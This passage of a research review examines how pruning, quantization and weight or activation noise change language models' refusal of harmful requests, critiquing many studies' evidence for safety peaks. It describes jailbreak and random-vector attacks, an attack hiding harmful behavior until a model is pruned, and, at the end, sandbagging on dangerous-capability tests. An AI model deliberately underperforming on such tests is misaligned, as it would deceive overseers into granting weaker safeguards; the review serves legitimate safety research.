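The match is suggestive, but it is a correlation over four doses in one model. Average sharpness leveled off at 20% and did not reverse, so sharpness alone can't explain why refusal fell at 30%. One could test the explanation directly by reducing attention to the template in an unpruned model and checking whether refusals rise. It would be easier to check whether attention also sharpened in Mistral, which gained nothing from pruning. Hasan and colleagues did neither, and limited this part of their analysis to LLaMA-2.

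Hasan and colleagues also compared perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. When a bare harmful task had the same perplexity under the intact model and the 20% pruned model, the same task inside a jailbreak template had higher perplexity under the pruned one. They take this as a sign that the pruned model is better at detecting artificial text. But pruning also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 6.94 to 7.16, so the effect could be general damage that is worse on unusual text. They report this comparison only for 20% sparsity, so it can't show whether the effect fades as refusal declines.

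The last piece of evidence is a linear regression simulation. Hasan and colleagues fitted models to noisy data with strongly correlated inputs, deleted the 30% of coefficients with the lowest WANDA scores, and measured the error on fresh data. The error fell significantly in nine of twelve settings, though never by much more than 2%, and rose in one. Nothing else changed, so pruning caused the improvement in generalization. But a regression model doesn't refuse requests, so the simulation shows only that the proposed mechanism is possible.

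### Light pruning in newer models

If light pruning were a general regularizer for safety, other chat models should benefit too. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that hides harmful behavior in a model until someone prunes it, but it also reports results from pruning the original, untampered models. Each model received 300 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies for harm on a five-point scale. The table gives the percentage of replies rated 4 or 5 for the untampered models under WANDA. The 2:4 pattern also removes half the weights, but it must remove two of every four consecutive weights, a layout that suits some chips.

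| Model | Unpruned | 20% | 50% | 50%, in 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |

At 20% sparsity, the largest change in the table is five replies out of 300. Egashira and colleagues also tried SparseGPT and magnitude pruning at 20%, which makes 21 comparisons in all. Attack success fell in eleven of them, rose in seven and stayed the same in three, never moving by more than 1.7 percentage points. That looks like random variation. At 50%, WANDA made every model worse, some only slightly. (Magnitude pruning at 50% lowered attack success in several models, but it also took Qwen2.5-7B's math score to zero.)

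These curves look flat at first and then worsen, but with only three doses, they would not show a small peak at 10% or 35%. The experiment also differed from the 2024 sweep because it pruned all the linear layers and did not wrap requests in the ten templates. Most of the models had little room to improve. Mistral-7B had more, since it gave harmful replies to 43.7% of requests, but light pruning didn't help it.

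In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to repeating the original doses. They pruned LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which answers questions about images and generates text with Vicuna-13B. A judge model sorted the replies to 420 harmful inputs into coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text.

| Sparsity | Refusal (%) | Harmful answer (%) | Incoherent (%) |
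|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 37.0 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 62.3 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 31.7 | 64.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 56.1 | 22.0 |

Refusal declines throughout. The first drop is about eight replies, so the curve might start out flat, but there is no sign of a rise. At 50% sparsity the model had lost almost half its refusals and was writing gibberish in their place, so a plot of harmful answers alone would make it look safest there.

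*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) likewise reports that pruning generally harms trustworthiness in models of around 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-3.1-8B's robustness, for example, fell by nearly 10%. The paper also found that the 2:4 pattern did worse than the looser 4:8 pattern at the same sparsity. Similarly, in the table of harmful replies, the 2:4 pattern did more harm in all seven models than unstructured pruning of the same number of weights. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine the dose, even within one pruning method.

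None of this newer evidence shows a clear gain from light, untargeted pruning.

### Pruning aimed at unsafe output

Pruning can make a model much safer when researchers choose which weights to remove for that purpose. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) collected a model's own safe and unsafe replies, computed WANDA scores for each group using only the reply tokens, and divided each weight's unsafe score by its safe one. A weight's size appears in both scores and nearly cancels, so the ratio mostly reflects which inputs are larger during unsafe replies. The researchers deleted 10% of the weights in the matrix with the highest overall ratio, recomputed the scores, and repeated until at least 3% of the model's parameters were gone. They kept whichever of the resulting versions did best on separate safety and usefulness data.

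They applied this to Mistral Instruct v0.2, the same model that gained almost nothing in the 2024 sweep. On the HarmBench test suite, its refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the share of unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. However, over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and a usefulness score out of ten fell from 8.07 to 7.13. Much of the gain therefore comes from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks risky. But in a Llama-3 variant whose safety had suffered in fine-tuning, unsafe replies fell from 20.2% to 3.7% and over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 24.3%.

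The cuts had to be spread over many small steps. When Si and colleagues removed 3% uniformly in one pass, Mistral's usefulness score dropped sharply to 2.70, and 11.2% of its replies were still unsafe.

They also varied how much they deleted at each step. Unsafe replies made up 7.5% of the total with 1% steps, 1.7% with 10% steps, 3.8% with 15% steps and 5.0% with 20% steps, so safety followed an inverted U that peaked at 10%. But the dose here is how much of a single matrix is deleted at each step. If the 3% stopping rule stayed the same, larger steps concentrated the damage in fewer places without necessarily removing more weights overall. The peak is therefore useful for tuning this procedure but can't be compared with a peak at 20% total sparsity.

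Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed far less, only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model. They used gradients to estimate how much each weight contributes to harmful replies, and spared weights that also matter for ordinary tasks. Harmful output under strong jailbreaks dropped sharply and most other abilities survived, but the pruned models over-refused. Deleting random weights of matching size did not reproduce the effect, nor did deleting the weights ranked just below the chosen ones. Targeted pruning at this small dose can therefore improve safety more than untargeted pruning has at any dose.

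### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning deletes entire transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between 12.5% and 25% of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the blocks that changed their input least. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% after it.

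These figures come from matching replies against a list of refusal phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 sampled replies. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the replies that weren't refusals were harmful. Many may not have been, because the same pruning left the models with at most 7% of their original math scores.

Depth pruning is also a poor way to look for a peak at low doses. The smallest possible cut to Llama-3.2-1B removes one of its sixteen blocks, or 6%. The short round of fine-tuning that developers normally add afterward to repair the damage can also greatly raise or lower refusal rates. The intact Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and repair without any safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

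### How far the 20% peak generalizes

Hasan and colleagues also pruned LLaMA-2 Chat's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and, separately, all linear layers together. Removing 20% from attention alone gave the highest refusal rate. They conclude that attention is the best place to prune, but the tests removed different numbers of weights. Attention holds about a third of this model's weights, so 20% of attention is only about 6% of the model, and 20% of all layers is roughly three times as much. A fairer comparison would be between 20% of the attention weights and about 10% of the MLP weights. Si and colleagues' search did favor attention, with 18 of the 27 matrices it pruned in Mistral-7B, but the other nine were in the MLP.

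The role of the starting model is equally unclear. Hasan and colleagues attribute the pattern across their three models to safety training, since LLaMA-2 Chat had the most of it and gained the most from pruning. Orgad and colleagues report a compatible result. They found that the weights behind harmful output were easier to separate from the rest in safety-trained models, and that this separation grew mainly after preference optimization in successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B.

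However, the three models in the 2024 sweep did not receive the same effective dose. Removing 30% of the attention weights raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 4.6% in LLaMA-2 Chat and 3.8% in Vicuna, but by only 0.1% in Mistral. Mistral may have shown no gain because pruning hardly disturbed it. A sweep to higher sparsity would distinguish the two explanations. Egashira and colleagues found no gain in Mistral-7B at 20% and a clear loss at 50%, which is some evidence against a hidden peak, but they did not test the range in between.

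Even for LLaMA-2 Chat, the peak may depend on the attack. In a test of just ten prompts with automatically generated attacks, the best sparsity was 30%. For now, the 20% figure is best treated as specific to LLaMA-2 Chat, attention-only WANDA pruning and those ten templates. It doesn't give developers a reason to expect a safety gain from pruning 20% of another model.

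## Dose sweeps of quantization

In most models, refusal stays roughly flat as the number of bits falls, and then collapses. Three models in the largest sweep instead refused harmful requests more often at 3 bits than at 16, by 7 to 15 percentage points, and then much less often at 2. But they also refused more harmless requests at 3 bits.

### What rounding does to a number

The simplest kind of quantization takes a group of numbers, finds the smallest and the largest, and spreads 2<sup>*b*</sup> allowed values evenly between them. The spacing is

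$$s = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1},$$

and each number moves to the nearest allowed value. Take a group of four numbers: 0, 0.25, 0.40 and 2.10.

| Bits | Spacing | 0.25 becomes | 0.40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.247 | 0.404 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

At 3 bits the two middle numbers become identical, and at 2 bits one of them disappears. The outlier, 2.10, causes this by stretching the grid for the whole group. Without it, the 2-bit spacing would be 0.13 and 0.25 would become 0.27.

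Removing a bit roughly doubles the spacing and quadruples the average squared error, so most of the absolute increase in both comes from the last bits removed. In the example, going from 8 bits to 4 widens the spacing by 0.13, going from 4 to 3 by another 0.16, and going from 3 to 2 by another 0.40. A plot of a model's refusals against bits would therefore be nearly flat and then drop, even if refusals declined in direct proportion to the spacing.

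Practical quantization methods are designed to limit rounding error. Many give each small group of weights its own scale. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, while AWQ rescales weights to protect those that matter most for typical activations. Both methods compute their adjustments from a small sample of text called the calibration set.

The errors from quantization also depend on which numbers a developer rounds. Weights are rounded once, so their errors are the same in every conversation. Activations are computed and rounded as the model runs, so their errors change with the input and even with the other requests in the same batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave six small models 500 multiple-choice items and then rearranged the batches. This changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the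 answers under LLM.int8(), which rounds weights and most activations to 8 bits, but at most 0.4% under NF4, which rounds only the weights, to 4 bits.

The attention cache holds a key vector and a value vector for each token in every layer. It grows with the conversation, so rounding it saves a lot of memory in long conversations, but the rounding errors affect every later token.

### The 4-bit gains of 2024

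The idea that moderate quantization can improve a model comes largely from *Decoding Compressed Trust* by Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024). They tested LLaMA-2 13B, its chat version and Vicuna 13B on a benchmark that scores eight aspects of trustworthiness from 0 to 100. At 8 bits, no score fell by 3 points or more. At 4 bits, the chat model's ethics score rose from 54.1 to 76.3 with GPTQ and to 62.8 with AWQ. No such gain appeared at 8 bits or 3 bits.

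Across the four precisions, this is an inverted U in ethics test scores, not in refusal. The test measures whether a model recognizes descriptions of immoral actions, including descriptions with added excuses. Hong and colleagues counted refusals to answer as correct, but this did not produce the gain, because the 4-bit GPTQ model refused less often than the original.

Fairness also rose by more than 5 points at 4 bits. In a test where the model predicted people's incomes after seeing 16 examples, GPTQ reduced the gap in error rates between men and women by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 8-bit model's improvement on this test was less useful because it came from declining to answer more than half the questions.

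These gains are uncertain for several reasons. They often appeared where the original model did badly, and the chat model was worse at ethics than its base model. The 4-bit GPTQ scores for ethics and fairness also varied by more than 5 points depending on the calibration set. A few large rises are unsurprising across eight aspects, two methods and three models, although Hong and colleagues report similar gains at 4 bits in the other two models.

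The losses at 3 bits were larger than the gains. With GPTQ, the toxicity score fell by about 50 points, and the chat model responded to 80% of the prompts in that test, compared with 10% to 60% at higher precisions. It had largely stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content.

Later work still cites the 2024 study as evidence that quantization can have a non-monotonic effect on safety. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) does, though it tests only 16, 8 and 4 bits. The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and its largest gain was in moral classification, so it is weak evidence of whether a current model will refuse a harmful request.

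### Rounding the attention cache

The cache study by Xu and colleagues uses much finer steps. They rounded the caches of nine models, with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters, to 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and added two models of 34 and 72 billion parameters to check the effect of size. They tested all six bit widths on 63 prompts of their own. On larger public test sets, they report results at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits.

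The 63 prompts include 19 direct harmful requests. DeepSeek-7B refused 17 of these with its cache at 16 bits, and it still refused all 17 at 8, 6 and 5 bits. It answered one of the 17 (5.9%) at 4 bits, 11 (64.7%) at 3 bits and 13 (76.5%) at 2 bits. Refusals of direct requests therefore stayed flat down to 5 bits and then fell, while refusals of jailbreaks began to fall earlier, with two of the original 13 already lost at 5 bits.

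Other models collapsed at different points. The next table shows the percentage of its original refusals that each model lost on AdvBench, a set of 520 plainly worded harmful requests.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 |
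| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 |

Testing bit widths in smaller steps puts Qwen's threshold even higher. Qwen lost 5 of its 18 refusals of direct requests at 6 bits and 15 of the 18 at 5 bits. A 4-bit cache, which does Gemma no harm, is therefore severely damaging for Qwen.

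Part of the difference is that the same number of bits produces different amounts of error. Qwen's average squared error at 6 bits was 0.089, about the same as DeepSeek's at 4 bits (0.094). But the amount of error doesn't explain everything. At 3 bits, Gemma had a slightly larger error than DeepSeek, 0.37 against 0.32, and kept every refusal of a direct request. (These comparisons are rough, because the size of the cached values also differs between models.)

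Xu and colleagues trace the rest to outliers. At each model's most sensitive layer, they replaced the shared scale with a separate one for each channel (a position in the key and value vectors). This prevented all of the refusal loss at that layer in Gemma and about half in Qwen. They propose that Gemma's refusal depends on channels with small values, which lose precision when a few channels with very large values set the shared scale, just as 0.25 lost precision because of 2.10 in the example.

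The remedies fit this account. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7% and used about 3% more memory. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen's loss at 4 bits, but keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits cut that loss from 90.3% to 1.9%.

Bit count is thus a poor measure of the dose, even within one model. In a widely used serving program, two 8-bit floating-point formats, which space their values unevenly, reduced Qwen's refusals by 30.3% and 7.1%. Evenly spaced 8-bit rounding reduced them by 0.2%.

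### Three peaks at 3 bits

The share of lost refusals can't show an increase in refusals, but Xu and colleagues also report overall refusal rates. On 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, three of the eleven models refused most often at 3 bits. The table compares those rates with the same models' over-refusal rates on 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. All figures are percentages, and the XSTest table has no 8-bit column.

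| Model | Requests refused | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Harmful | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| | Harmless | 7.6 | – | 7.2 | 30.4 | 85.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Harmful | 63.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 50.0 |
| | Harmless | 12.0 | – | 13.6 | 22.4 | 82.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Harmful | 50.6 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 57.8 | 24.1 |
| | Harmless | 4.4 | – | 2.4 | 14.8 | 92.4 |

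These rises are too large to be explained by a few labeling errors. Mistral-Small refused 203 of the 320 harmful requests at 16 bits and 250 at 3 bits. LLaMA-3.1 lost 25 of its original refusals at 3 bits but gained 61 new ones, so the study's main measure shows 12% damage at the dose where refusal is highest.

The evidence that the peaks recur is mixed. LLaMA-3.1 also peaked at 3 bits on AdvBench, rising from 93.1% to 96.3% before falling to 40.6%. Mistral-Small had almost no room to improve on AdvBench because it started at 98.1%. Yi-1.5-34B started at 94.8% and showed no rise at 3 bits. None of the other eight models gained more than about 3 points on HarmBench at any precision.

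The over-refusal figures are evidence against calling any of this a safety improvement. LLaMA-3.1 refused four times as many harmless requests at 3 bits as at 16. Some of its new refusals may just be garbled text, since its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31.0. The study checked its automatic judge against human labels, and its instructions told the labelers to count garbled text as refusal. Mistral-Small's perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 12.0, so its curve is probably a real peak in the tendency to refuse, though a separate label for coherence would make the evidence more convincing.

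At 2 bits, over-refusal and unsafe compliance rose together in all eleven models. Yi-1.5-9B refused 2.0% of the safe XSTest prompts at 16 bits and 85.2% at 2 bits, but at 2 bits it also answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models could no longer tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. That seems right, although perplexity at 2 bits was also about ten or more times higher in every model, and much of the text may have been unreadable.

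### Quality scores miss the drop

Perplexity was a poor guide to safety in the cache study, although developers often assume that a quantized model is still safe if its general quality has held up. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. LLaMA-3.1's perplexity nearly quintupled at 3 bits, but it lost 1.7% of its refusals.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the assumption for weights. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Each model has builds at several quantization levels in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and most also have 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. Including the unquantized baselines, there are 51 combinations of model and format. Kadadekar tested each one for refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and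 used three measures of answer quality, such as similarity to a reference answer.

In nine builds, refusal fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. These nine included seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds. The most extreme was a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 8.5 points higher than the original on similarity to reference answers and refused 68 points less often. A tenth build narrowly missed the quality criterion. When a second model relabeled 11,470 replies, all ten stayed in the same category.

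The paper's other main result is weaker than it sounds. For each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. But with six models and only a handful of builds for each, noise alone would usually produce this. If each sign were a coin flip, a pairing would have mixed signs 97% of the time. Kadadekar also treats the dangerous builds as the decisive evidence, and they are enough to show that good quality scores don't justify skipping safety tests.

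The GGUF ladder also provides the best available data for detecting a peak under weight quantization, because it has six steps below full precision. The next table gives the largest increase or decrease in refusal in any of the six models, as scored by the model judge.

| GGUF build | Nominal bits | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 2.7 |
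| Q4_K_M | 4 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 16.4 |

Any peak between 8 and 4 bits was therefore smaller than 3 points in every model tested. A gain at 3 or 2 bits remains possible because the table omits the direction of each change, but the builds Kadadekar singles out at those levels all refused less. The AWQ and GPTQ builds, also nominally 4-bit, changed refusal by up to 57 and 51 points, respectively. Plotting them on the same axis as Q4_K_M would create an abrupt change at 4 bits that isn't caused by the number of bits.

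### Apparent peaks in short ladders

Many studies compare only the original model with an 8-bit and a 4-bit build. Three formats are the minimum for showing a peak, but the peak then depends on a single measurement. If the formats didn't differ, the middle one would still score highest by chance about a third of the time.

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on AdvBench. The pooled refusal rate was 59.2% at 16 bits, 60.9% at 8 and 55.0% at 4. The apparent peak at 8 bits comes mostly from SmolLM2-1.7B, the only model that changed significantly there. Its refusal rate rose by 12.3 points, which accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.7 points in the pooled rise.

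When the researchers generated SmolLM2's replies again in two different batch orders, the refusal rate at 8 bits still rose by 9 to 10 points in both, even though only 4% of the 8-bit replies were identical and 35 of the 520 labels changed. Over-refusal did not change significantly at 8 bits in any of the eight models. At 4 bits, SmolLM2 refused far fewer harmful requests than the original model did.

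So this model may have a real peak, but the two quantized builds are not two doses of the same perturbation. The 8-bit build uses LLM.int8(), which rounds both weights and activations, while the 4-bit build uses NF4, which rounds only weights. The gain could come from rounding activations and the loss from rounding weights, in which case neither kind of rounding would necessarily produce an inverted U on its own.

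*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured how often four versions of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 300 unsafe requests. The rate was 14.7% for the original, 13.3% at 8 bits, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding. AWQ is also a 4-bit method here, so the four versions cover only three doses. The apparent safety peak at AWQ is an improvement of 11 replies over the original, which is well within sampling error for two independent samples of this size. On a separate test of deceptive requests, the AWQ version complied slightly more often than the original.

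The pattern also did not recur in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which fulfilled 56.7%, 59.8%, 60.2% and 77.6% of unsafe requests in the same four formats. The final rise is hard to interpret because a check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the plain 4-bit replies as incoherent.

Testing more bit-widths would help, but each build would still be only one sample of the possible rounding errors at its precision. Kaya found that builds with equal bits per weight can shift refusal by different amounts, and that 8-bit builds changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment by Prasad and Pal which found that sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, can matter more than 4-bit rounding.

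A convincing sweep of weight quantization would use one rounding method at every bit width from 8 to 2 and make several quantized versions at each width, each with a different calibration set. Hong and colleagues made three versions each at 4 and 3 bits but none at 5 or 6. Kadadekar covered the widths but did not report multiple versions at each one.

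## Dose sweeps of random noise

With random noise, unlike quantization, researchers can draw as many samples at any dose as their compute allows, which makes it easier to tell a real curve from chance. In safety-trained models, refusal mostly stays flat and then falls as the noise grows, or falls from the start. The clearest rise and fall is in the test scores of models that underperform on purpose.

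### How researchers scale the noise

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Adding it to a weight matrix gives

$$W' = W + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where ε holds one independent number per weight, with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the dose. When an input *x* passes through the matrix, each output shifts by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖*x*‖.

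The same σ affects layers unequally. At σ = 0.002, the noise is a tenth the size of the weights in a layer where they are typically 0.02, but 40% of their size in a layer where they are typically 0.005. Peng and colleagues avoid this by scaling the noise to each layer, so in the first of those layers their α = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues add the same noise to all parameters. (They label their doses 1, 1.5 and 2, which must be in some smaller unit, because noise with a standard deviation of 1 would swamp the weights.)

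Liu and colleagues measure activation noise relative to the standard deviation of the activations. *NoisyCoconut* (2026), which adds noise to a model's internal states to generate several different lines of reasoning, divides the length of the noise vector by the length of the activation vector. The two scales are roughly equal when activations average near zero, but the same dose doesn't do the same damage in both studies. The models in *NoisyCoconut* stayed within 2–5% of their normal accuracy at a ratio of 0.2, while Liu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B dropped from 67.8% to 56.9% on eleven tasks at 0.10. The difference probably depends on the tasks and on where and how often the noise enters the network.

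### Why each dose needs many draws

In a space with billions of dimensions, all noise vectors with the same σ have almost exactly the same length, but they differ in direction, which can determine whether the model refuses. Peng and colleagues show this by moving LLaMA-2 Chat's weights the same distance both ways along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple math problem and also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused to help with viruses but got confused by the math problem.

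Detecting rare effects takes even more random vectors. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) added random vectors to the activations of Falcon3-7B and asked it for bomb-making instructions. At the worst dose, 4% of 1,000 vectors made it comply. An experiment with three vectors would have missed this effect 88% of the time.

The zero dose also needs repeats, because a small "peak" over a single unperturbed run could easily be run-to-run variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) generated replies with five random seeds and no added noise. Even at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts got different safety labels across seeds, depending on the model. Part of this variation came from the judge.

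### Noise in the activations

Liu and colleagues cite Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz's (2025) finding that Gaussian noise in the activations raised harmful output by up to 27%. In Liu and colleagues' own sweep of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, low doses only made the model less safe. The share of harmful requests answered without a stock refusal phrase rose from 13.3% with no noise to 16.5%, 23.7%, 31.5% and 56.0% at four increasing doses. Only the HarmBench classifier showed a drop in harmful replies at the highest dose, where perplexity had risen from 8.3 to 22.3. This drop is hardly a recovery of safety, because replies that garbled are often useless to an attacker.

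Weight noise harmed refusal less than activation noise did at a similar level of general damage. At the highest weight-noise dose, perplexity was 20.8, close to the 22.3 for activation noise, but only 28.3% of replies lacked a refusal phrase. As with quantization, a model's general quality is a poor predictor of its refusals.

Korznikov and colleagues instead draw one random vector and add it to every token's activation at a single layer. Their doses are also much larger, from 0.75 to 2 times the average length of an activation. On the bomb-making prompt, Falcon3-7B complied most often at a dose of 1.0, while Llama3-8B's compliance reached 8% at 2.0, the highest dose tested. Across 100 harmful requests and 1,000 vectors, average compliance was 17% for Llama3-8B at 2.0 and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B at 1.5.

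Falcon's curve is an inverted U in harm, so safety is worst at a middle dose. Safety then seems to improve because the judge's instructions are to count every incoherent reply as safe. A sweep that started at 1.0 would show safety rising with noise, but the rise would reflect the collapse of the model's language. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* put harmful compliance under random vectors at 2–27%, while the conference version gives 1–13%.

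### The safety basin

The safety basin that Peng and colleagues found with weight noise is the best evidence for a flat curve with a sudden drop. They perturbed the weights of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models along random directions, from α = −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of about 0.05, and tested each perturbed copy on 80 harmful requests. Attack success jumped almost like a step function at the edge of the basin.

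The list of refusal phrases used for scoring counts gibberish as a successful attack, which inflates the attack success rate at the outer edge of the sweep, where the text becomes incoherent. But LLaMA-2 Chat stopped refusing before its perplexity rose, which happened only when α was beyond about 0.4 in either direction. Scoring the responses with a safety classifier also showed a basin. The drop in measured safety is therefore mostly a real loss of refusal in a model that still writes fluently.

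Later studies report the same shape. *HarmRLVR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on harmful tasks. Before training, the model had a wide basin and an attack success rate of 2.5%. Afterward, the basin had almost vanished and attack success was high at every dose. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also describes the boundary as sharp, with little gradual decline before it.

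Liu and colleagues' weight-noise curve seems to contradict this because it declines steadily, but the flat part may lie entirely below their lowest dose, which had already raised perplexity from 8.3 to 10.4. They also used harder requests, with attack success rates of 8% to 13% before any noise was added, so there were more borderline refusals that noise could turn into compliance.

### What the VISAGE score averages away

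Peng and colleagues summarize a basin in one number, the VISAGE score. With attack success as the measure, it is

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - \text{ASR}(\alpha)\big], \qquad \text{ASR}(\alpha) < 100,$$

averaged over several random directions. ASR is the attack success rate in percent, and *U* means that every α in the range is equally likely. A higher score means a safer neighborhood. They drew eight directions for LLaMA-2 Chat, found that three gave nearly the same average, and used three from then on. LLaMA-2 Chat scored 85.3 with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 80.7 without one. Mistral Instruct v0.1 fell from 74.1 to 20.8.

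The score is useful for ranking models or repair methods. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, reports 56.1 for its own method and between 21.1 and 32.1 for three alternatives. Small differences mean little, because Peng and colleagues list Vicuna v1.5 at 73.3 in one place and 77.4 in another, a gap nearly as large as the effect of LLaMA-2's system prompt.

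The score does not show whether the curve has a peak. Suppose attack success starts at 20%, and a little noise lowers it to 10% along one direction and raises it to 30% along another. The average is still 20%, so the curve looks flat even though attack success changed along both directions. Averaging also hides thresholds. If safety collapses at α = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 along three directions, average attack success rises in three steps, which resembles a steady decline in safety that no single copy of the model would show. Using 100 directions, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* does, makes the average more precise but hides just as much of the variation between directions.

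Read literally, the condition in the formula excludes every point where all attacks succeed. A model that is perfectly safe up to α = 0.1 and fully unsafe beyond it would score 100, the same as a model that is safe up to 0.4. Including those points would change the scores to 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest a separate measure of width, which would be closer to a threshold.

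### When a little noise makes a model safer

Peng and colleagues found two exceptions to the flat basin. When Vicuna v1.5 ran without its system prompt, some slightly perturbed copies resisted harmful requests better than the original did. Jailbreak prompts also failed under small amounts of noise, as mentioned earlier. For LLaMA-2 Chat, however, this second result is based on six prompts, so a single prompt moves the curve by almost 17 percentage points. Four of the six worked on the original model.

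A short calculation shows when to expect such gains. Let *f* be any smooth measure of harm, θ the original weights, *v* a standard Gaussian vector and ρ the noise size. First-order effects average out over random directions, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta + \rho v)\big] - f(\theta) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\text{tr}\,H,$$

where tr *H* adds up the curvature of *f* over all weights. Safety training pushes a model toward a low point of harm, where the curvature is mostly positive, so noise makes things worse on average. Noise can help when the original weights are an unusually bad point for the prompts in question.

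Jailbreak prompts create that situation because of how they are selected. Attackers search for wording that defeats one set of weights, and researchers keep the prompts that succeed, so almost any change to the model will break some of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who searches again, against several noisy copies at once, may remove much of the gain. The rise in measured safety is real, but it applies to old attacks on a changed model and tells us little about that model's general safety.

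### Models that underperform on purpose

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a sandbagging model could get weaker safeguards than it should. Sandbagging makes the model's original weights perform unusually badly on the test, so adding noise to them might raise the score.

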